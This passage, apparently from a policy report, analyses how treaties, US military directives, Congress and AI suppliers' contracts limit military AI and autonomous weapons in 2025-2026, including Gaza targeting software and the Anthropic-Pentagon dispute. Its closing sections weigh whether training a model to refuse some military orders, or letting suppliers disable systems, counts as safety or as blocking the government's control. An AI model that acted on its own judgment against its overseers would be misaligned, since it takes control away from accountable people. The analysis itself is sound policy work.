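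Proportionality is even harder to automate. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, perhaps better than a tired analyst can. But the law gives no formula for weighing harm to those people against the military value of the target, so someone has to make that judgement and answer for it.

These rules score well on the coverage test's third question because they apply before an attack, but poorly on the last two because no outside body checks a target in advance and punishment is rare. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly believed a wrong recommendation has usually committed no crime, even if the belief was careless. The International Criminal Court can try some cases, but the US, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined it.

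### Who reviews a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I comes closest to the licensing required for aircraft and medicines. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins during development, when the design is easier to change.

Each state reviews its own weapons. Britain uses military lawyers at a defence ministry centre that also writes doctrine. The US is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy, using lawyers from the armed service that wants the weapon. Sweden uses a panel of lawyers, doctors and engineers. Most parties to the protocol have never shown that they have a standing review procedure. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and they rarely do, partly because a review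 describes what a weapon can't do. So even when a government truthfully says it reviews all its weapons, outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever stopped one.

Unlike an artillery shell, a system that learns can also change during or after its legal review. Engineers may retrain a target-recognition model every week as the enemy repaints its trucks. If a review takes three months, the reviewed version will be about 13 updates old by the end, and each update can change which objects the model mistakes for a truck. A model that keeps learning during a mission could differ from the reviewed version before the mission ends.

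A change plan approved in advance, like those the US drug regulator accepts for medical software, would work better than reviewing every update, which isn't realistic. Drafts in the UN talks partly took this approach. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It also provides that they should ensure a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including through real-time learning. Both provisions met difficulties in 2026.

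### What the UN talks are about

The draft is part of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through protocols. Since 2014, the parties have discussed autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over the work in 2017, and in 2023 the parties told it to formulate by consensus "elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be a treaty.

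The December 2025 draft has two tiers. The upper tier prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with humanitarian law, and any whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. The lower tier allows other autonomous weapons under conditions. A person must exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time.

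Most of the upper tier repeats existing law, since using a weapon that can't comply with humanitarian law is already illegal. The lower tier could add more because it can set limits that an engineer can check before launch, such as whether a drone can fly for only 30 minutes inside a marked area. Lawyers, by contrast, usually judge whether an attack was proportionate after it has happened.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the US insisted on the word "lethal" in the draft text. Most states wanted to drop it, because a weapon isn't lethal or non-lethal by nature and the word might exclude systems that maim people or destroy buildings. The December draft keeps the word but adds that a weapon still counts even if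 it can be used without killing.

States also argued over whether the definition should require a weapon to identify a target as well as select and attack it. India, Japan and Singapore said it should, because they feared the talks would otherwise cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the UK thought that selection already includes identification. Bruun and colleagues observe that these arguments over definitions come from states' interests in how much a future instrument would cover.

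The most important legal disagreement is about human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, hold that humanitarian law already requires human judgement and control, if only implicitly. The US regards them as good ways to comply with the law, but not as requirements in themselves. If the US is right, an army could lawfully use a machine without human control whenever it followed the law as well as a person would.

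### What fell out of the text in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, late on the last day. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that same day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that most countries supported the draft but that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over six months, and the US had formally approached at least six governments for support.

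The Washington Post later gave a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. 谭 (2026) summarised it for China's state news agency in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) did so in India. American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review military targets identified by AI. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

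The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* documents part of this in an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, where governments discussed the report a few days later. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made at the last minute. France listed what was still missing, including reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The US agreed that the group had not settled when and how to review modifications, and blamed a lack of time. So the adopted text lacks, among other provisions, those that would have dealt with learning systems.

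According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the adopted text includes measures on keeping a responsible human chain of command, limiting targets, time and area, and stopping an autonomous weapon where feasible. Other measures address bias in data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. Under the text, responsibility for using such a weapon "cannot be transferred" to a machine.

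Governments and campaigners disagree about how significant the result is. The group's Dutch chair called it monumental. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) considered it a positive signal at a time of deep divisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the report weaker than the progress made in the talks, but good enough to start negotiations.

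The ICRC is the most useful judge of the outcome because it set out its criteria beforehand. In August, ICRC (2026) welcomed the draft as capturing much of the substance of the talks. In a second paper that month, ICRC (2026) asked for more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted other autonomous weapons limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out a house that becomes a target because of who is inside. After the September session, it concluded that the experts had only confirmed general principles, as 日本時事新聞 reports. A ban on weapons whose effects users can't predict was dropped despite broad support. That is probably the worst loss for irreversible uses, because commanders can't take precautions against effects they can't predict.

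### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, to decide what to do with the text. The Japanese account shows that the proposals differed widely.

| Proposal | What to write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
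| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The US argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also said in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. These arguments have some force, since a weapon that recognises a school bus and aborts would save lives, and states are slow to join protocols. The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers had 111 parties by May 2026. But a non-binding text would let each army decide whether its own weapons are predictable enough.

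Early on November 21, the conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts will meet for two weeks in 2027, starting on March 1, and report to the parties in 2028. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, under which they only collected elements. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

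It is not certain who blocked the stronger mandate. 日本時事新聞 notes that the final document names no objectors, though the document does record that the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. Jurist attributes the failure to major military powers including the US and Russia, while the Swiss broadcaster's report reproduced by Ziegler names only the US.

The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the drafts in the closed-door talks and blames Russia for the final refusal and the US for weakening the text earlier in the week. On Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". By about 2:00 on Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the word "protocol" and proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions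 and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30.

These accounts are compatible. The United States and Russia had both publicly opposed a binding mandate, and under the consensus rule either could have blocked one alone. The claim that Russia in particular refused the last compromise rests on what people told one well-informed author. The United States may have been content to let Russia object, but nobody has shown that.

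Consensus among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is hard to reach even without determined opponents. If each government were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In practice most governments follow a few large ones, so the outcome depends on the states with the most advanced weapons. Japan, India and South Korea defend the CCW as a forum for this reason. A treaty without the US, Russia, China and Israel would not restrict those countries' weapons, though it might still influence what their allies buy. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so those four governments keep their veto over a binding CCW protocol. Campaigners have begun to discuss other routes.

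### How many states want a treaty?

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, without specifying a binding outcome. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 supporting states, 66 of them CCW parties. During the Review Conference, it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

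Votes on the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolutions look more lopsided, because the Assembly decides by majority.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Draft on autonomous weapons, disarmament committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

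The US, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against all three texts. The US had supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of American administration. China abstained on the two texts on autonomous weapons but neither opposed nor abstained on the broader one.

The October text called on the CCW parties to proceed to negotiations on an instrument. A government can vote for that while preferring guidelines, so the 163 states that voted for it did not necessarily favour a ban. The difference between 163 and 98 is a fair measure of how much support depends on leaving open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

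Resolution 80/58 deals with military AI in general, including logistics, intelligence and advice to commanders. It followed a report for which the Secretary-General had asked governments about military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Many of them warned that the risks are greatest when AI supports decisions to use force, and that AI shortens the time for making those decisions. The resolution's only concrete step was to schedule three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

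### The summits and the Political Declaration

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the US and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number accepted a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its list of principles, and the US and China did not.

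The principles became more specific over those three years while the largest military powers dropped out. The added detail may have led them to drop out, since a vague text is easier to sign, but American policy on international AI agreements had also changed by 2026.

The US launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the first summit. It took its final form in November 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states pledge to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", and to test systems throughout their working lives. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

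On paper, the declaration's list suits irreversible uses well because it calls for action before a system is used and singles out the uses with the worst outcomes. It also covers decision-support software, which the CCW talks do not. But the declaration isn't binding, has no inspectors or penalties, and has not been endorsed by Russia or China. Each endorsing government can also decide for itself which applications are high-consequence.

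### Why targeting software falls outside the talks

Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon is autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages a target "without intervention by a human operator". This excludes a program that proposes a house as a target for an officer to approve and a pilot to bomb. The text adopted in September makes the distinction more clearly by excluding weapons where the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and when to strike it.

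There are three sensible reasons for a line of this kind. Every modern army uses computers to plan attacks, so a treaty on all such computer use would have to regulate maps and spreadsheets. It would also require governments to open their intelligence work to scrutiny, which they refuse to do even with allies. And when a person makes the decision, a court can hold that person responsible.

The talks cover drones that find their own targets but not systems that propose targets for an officer to approve. Yet an officer who approves 200 proposals in a shift after a glance at each has little more influence on the outcome than one who launches such a drone, and a mistake by either system kills the same people. A requirement that people review targets identified by AI would have partly addressed this gap, but the US and Russia reportedly removed it along with other clauses.

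Article 36 may not fill the gap either, because it applies to a "weapon, means or method of warfare". Software that influences which buildings an army bombs is arguably part of its method, and a cautious state would review it. But another state could argue that the weapon is the bomb, which passed legal review years ago.

### Gaza

The best-documented cases come from Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Much of the detail comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to reporters, so it matters what the military itself has confirmed.

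| System | What the Israeli military has said | What journalists have reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | It uses AI to produce targets quickly, and analysts check each one | The system proposed buildings faster than staff could examine them carefully |
| Lavender | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack | It scored Gaza's residents and marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants |
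| Machine translation | It uses technology to help analysts, who make the decisions | Translation errors got into target files |

Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said that it had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its targeting system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021. There is no comparable public evidence on autonomous weapons. In the best-known early case, UN investigators said a drone may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it remains unclear whether it attacked anyone without an operator.

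The account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. They said that after a sample check found the system right about 90% of the time, officers could treat its output almost as an order. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

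The check also missed important mistakes. It would remove a woman the software had mistaken for a militant, but not a policeman or an aid worker who had inherited a militant's old phone. Detectives have the same difficulty when they compare a suspect's face with the photograph that facial recognition software chose.

The military denies using AI to decide who is a terrorist and says that analysts must independently verify each target. Both accounts could be partly true, since written orders may require verification that officers skip under pressure. If the 20-second check happened as described, it is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and the operator of a missile-defence battery has only seconds. But the officers said that the army often waited for a man to come home at night before bombing the house,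 so it would have had time for a longer check.

The same officers said that in the first weeks of the war their superiors accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The military disputes their account of its rules on proportionality. If the figure is right, people chose it, and better software would not have made the strikes proportionate. A more accurate program would have identified more of the intended men, but the strikes would still have killed their families.

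Smaller failures can be just as lethal, even in software as far removed from autonomous weapons as a translation tool. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that a machine translation from Arabic had confused a word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for a payment. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, and it could have put people discussing money on a target list.

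### Iran in 2026

US forces confirmed that they were using AI at a large scale in the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools helped them sift through large amounts of data in seconds, and that people always made the final decision on what to strike. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's Maven system, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, had proposed and ranked hundreds of targets. The military has not published how many of these its officers rejected, so outsiders cannot judge how much human review affected what was struck.

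On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and by Iranian officials' count killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry traced the strike to outdated intelligence about the building, which had once belonged to the naval base next door. Nobody has shown publicly that AI proposed the school as a target, and the old data could also have misled a planner working without AI.

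The case still bears on how armies should use such software. A system that ranks targets from a database uses the entries as they are, and an officer who sees only the ranked list has no reason to suspect that an entry is ten years old. Checking recent satellite pictures of each building would satisfy the rule on precautions much better than a second signature. Neither the US nor Israel is bound by Article 36, and no treaty requires any state to test targeting software for stale data before going to war.

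## How do armed forces and AI suppliers limit military use?

Because treaties leave much to each state, most limits that apply before a first strike come from the military's own orders, the legislature that funds it, or the companies that sell it AI. The United States publishes more of these rules than Russia or China does. In 2026, the president ordered a rewrite of the main American rule, a Senate committee voted to put much of it into law, and the Pentagon tried to cut off a supplier that insisted on its own limits.

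### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The main rule is a Pentagon order first issued in 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is its second version. It binds everyone in the department and sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have suggested it does.

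How strict the conditions are depends on who picks the target. If an officer sends a missile against a particular column of tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and decides when to fire. If the officer sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group. An autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

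1. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intends, and takes account of the risk to anyone who isn't a target. Lawyers complete a preliminary review.
2. The armed service tests the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool them.
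3. Before the weapon enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check the test results, the training and the controls for switching functions off. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have finished a full review.
4. Once the weapon is in service, its owners monitor it and test any changes. If new algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved, both senior reviews start again.

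The last step deals with weapons that change after their review. The American rule is stricter on this point than the text adopted at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews but still need testing. They include all semi-autonomous weapons, and defensive systems that attack objects under an operator's supervision, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Exempting the defensive systems is reasonable because a crew facing twenty missiles at once has no time to choose among them.

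The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers much of the software that armies use to find targets. If a weapon has a built-in feature that points out targets to its operator, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous. A separate program that ranks buildings for a planning staff is arguably not a weapon, and it would not be subject to the senior reviews even if it were one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system.

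### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. A commander who studies a stretch of sea, finds no civilian ships there, and releases drones to hunt warships for an hour could meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

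Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one in the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person selects the targets, but the directive allows weapons that select their own. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to deploy the weapon.

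The directive sets no numerical limit on failures, such as aviation's one in a billion. Under it, developers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Some such qualification is unavoidable, because a weapon that never fires would have the lowest risk but be useless.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. On a close reading, the waiver covers only the approvals and their accompanying checklist. The separate duties to test a weapon and review its legality still apply.

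All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, and outsiders can't see what they decide. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, noted that as of 2019 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review. The reviews may have discouraged weak proposals before anyone submitted them, or the Pentagon may have classified most weapons as semi-autonomous, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

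### Orders to move faster

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time, and its leaders have been pushing to adopt AI faster. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in an AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth also called for the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release.

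Hegseth's argument has some merit, because losing a war is also irreversible. But the balance he describes can't be the same for every use, and the memo, as quoted, does not distinguish between uses. Trying a model early is a good way to learn if it drafts travel claims, where poor alignment costs the department money. If the model helps choose targets, people will have died before the department can learn from its first mistake.

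President Trump followed on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing them.

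The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. The account above follows the 2023 text, which any later update may have changed. A yearly review could keep the directive up to date with the technology, but it also gives each year's leadership a chance to loosen it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets from causing attacks on American troops. He warned that the US could also lose its bases or overflight rights in other countries after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need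 an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a narrower update of the definitions.

The June memorandum also cancelled a rule that dealt directly with irreversible harm. The framework issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security listed forbidden uses, including using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without both rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The June memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. The replacement should resemble the rules for civilian agencies in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which might fill part of the gap that M-25-21 leaves by excluding national security systems. A separate annex on sensitive matters is classified.

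The Pentagon is also reorganising for these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's planners had deadlines for setting it up.

### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain why. The 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act covers the waivers.

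According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a waiver notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon has 30 days after granting a waiver to send it. If the deputy secretary had signed a waiver on February 28, 2026, the first day of the air campaign against Iran, Congress might not have heard of it until March 30. The notice can embarrass an official who grants waivers carelessly, but it can't stop the first use. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send a second notice if a waiver runs past its expected end.

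Section 1533, which covers more than weapons, requires the Pentagon to form a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Congress did not specify what results a model needs to pass. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must have assessed its "major" systems by January 1, 2028. If the military does adopt new models within 30 days of release, a model released in January 2027 could be in use for about eleven months before the 2028 deadline.

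A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year and it isn't used solely for research or testing. The threshold saves assessors from examining every small tool, and it still covers some important systems, such as Maven, the targeting system that American forces reportedly used against Iran, which had more than 20,000 users by 2025. But the number of users is a poor guide to the number of people a system can kill. The threshold would include an office assistant with 50,000 users but exclude a program that proposes targets to 40 analysts, even if each analyst approved ten targets a day, for a total of 400.

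Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the most sensitive programs tend to have the fewest users. Basumallik and colleagues think it plausible that some of the most powerful systems will fall below the threshold, and they find it unclear how far the framework will apply to systems that aren't major. An autonomous weapon with a small crew would still need review under Directive 3000.09, but targeting software with a few dozen users could fall outside both rules. A threshold based on how the output is used would match the risk better, and the act already directs the team to set assessment levels by the risk of each use.

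The other AI provisions in the 2026 act are similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a cybersecurity policy for all military AI and a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI. The policy must cover threats such as poisoned training data. The prohibition among these provisions applies to suppliers rather than uses. With some exceptions, the Pentagon may not buy or use AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

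### The Senate committee's proposals for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next defence act. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text came largely from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it would also write the directive's senior reviews into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish them on its own.

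The committee tried to specify what "appropriate" human judgment requires. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it, and take manual control through fail-safes. The system would keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Before a weapon enters service, it is easier for an engineer to check most of these features than to check whether human judgment is "appropriate".

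The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Incident reports would help less in war than in aviation, because crews may not know that they hit the wrong target and have reasons not to ask.

The committee's draft has two main weaknesses. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. And according to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft does not say what happens to the existing waiver. The House version was less extensive, giving the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requiring procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets parts of both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

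None of this was law by December 9, 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had released separate versions of the bill the day before, and Cole's *Competing defense bills emerge* (2026) describes their failure to agree on a compromise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the autonomy of unmanned ships and on autonomous defences against small drones. The headings of its first two titles, on procurement and research, include nothing like the Senate committee's framework. This is only weak evidence that the House dropped the framework, because Congress put the 2026 provisions on waivers and model assessment in much later titles. The human responsibility rule, the fail-safes and the incident repository could still be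 included or dropped until both chambers pass the same text.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress was asking for reports, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. It signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and its Claude model was soon running on classified networks. The terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but not for helping people choose targets.

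Hegseth's January memo required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Arms Control Today called the Pentagon's actions unprecedented.

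Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves, and said the company had offered to help improve them. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with the technology. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that, as far as the company knew, neither exception had hindered a mission.

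The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a company deciding what the armed forces may do. Unlike soldiers, who answer to elected leaders and the law, a supplier answers to its owners. A commander under missile attack can't stop to check whether a company's policy covers the situation. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, the military would have to plan around dozens of company policies.

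The Pentagon and Anthropic mostly agreed on what the military should do now but disagreed sharply about who should decide. The Pentagon's assurance about weapons was weaker than its assurance about surveillance, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 allows them. "Any lawful use" therefore includes the use that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The Pentagon's reviews are meant to catch unreliable weapons, but they are based on a directive that officials can waive and that the president ordered officials to rewrite a few months later.

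The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of ending the contract and buying from another supplier. Anthropic sued over the designation. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were likely unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Neither ruling was final, and the situation may have changed since.

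### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and later published parts of the agreement. Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified work, but the terms of those agreements are known mainly from press reports.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance |
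| OpenAI | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Google, as reported | Should not be used without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto | The same |
| xAI, as reported | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

OpenAI's clause on weapons resembles Anthropic's but excludes much less. It applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control. As further safeguards, OpenAI kept its own safety filters and supplied the model only through the cloud, which makes the model hard to build into a drone that must work without a connection. The company also said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. If a court agreed, the 2023 directive would still bind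 the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models after the Pentagon replaced it with a looser one.

Google's position has changed the most. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Maven, the company promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025.

### What a contract can do

The parties can write a contract much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and the contract can take effect before the first use. It can also cover software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the terms by training the model to refuse certain requests or by cutting off access, and few public rules on military AI can be enforced as quickly.

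A contract binds only the company that signs it, and the buyer can go elsewhere. One willing supplier is enough to defeat a limit, just as one government's refusal is enough to block a rule in the UN talks on weapons, which need every government's consent. If the Pentagon approaches four suppliers and each is 80% likely to refuse a particular use, independently of the others, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The Pentagon therefore has about a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier. It could also use a model with published weights, whose developer has no practical way to stop it.

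Breaches of contract are also hard to detect and challenge. A company may see little of what happens on a classified network. People harmed by a military strike are not parties to the contract and can't enforce it. A company that does discover a breach has to weigh complaining against the risk of losing future sales.

The June memorandum weakens suppliers' direct means of enforcing limits. In it, the White House told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

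There is a good reason for this, since a supplier that switched off a missile-defence system during an attack could cause the deaths it wanted to prevent. But the wording may cover more than remote off switches. Training a model to refuse orders to attack without human approval also prevents a use, and it is unclear whether agencies will treat that training as a safety feature or a forbidden restriction. If they treat it as a forbidden restriction, suppliers will have to rely on the government's written promises, which only the government will be able to enforce.

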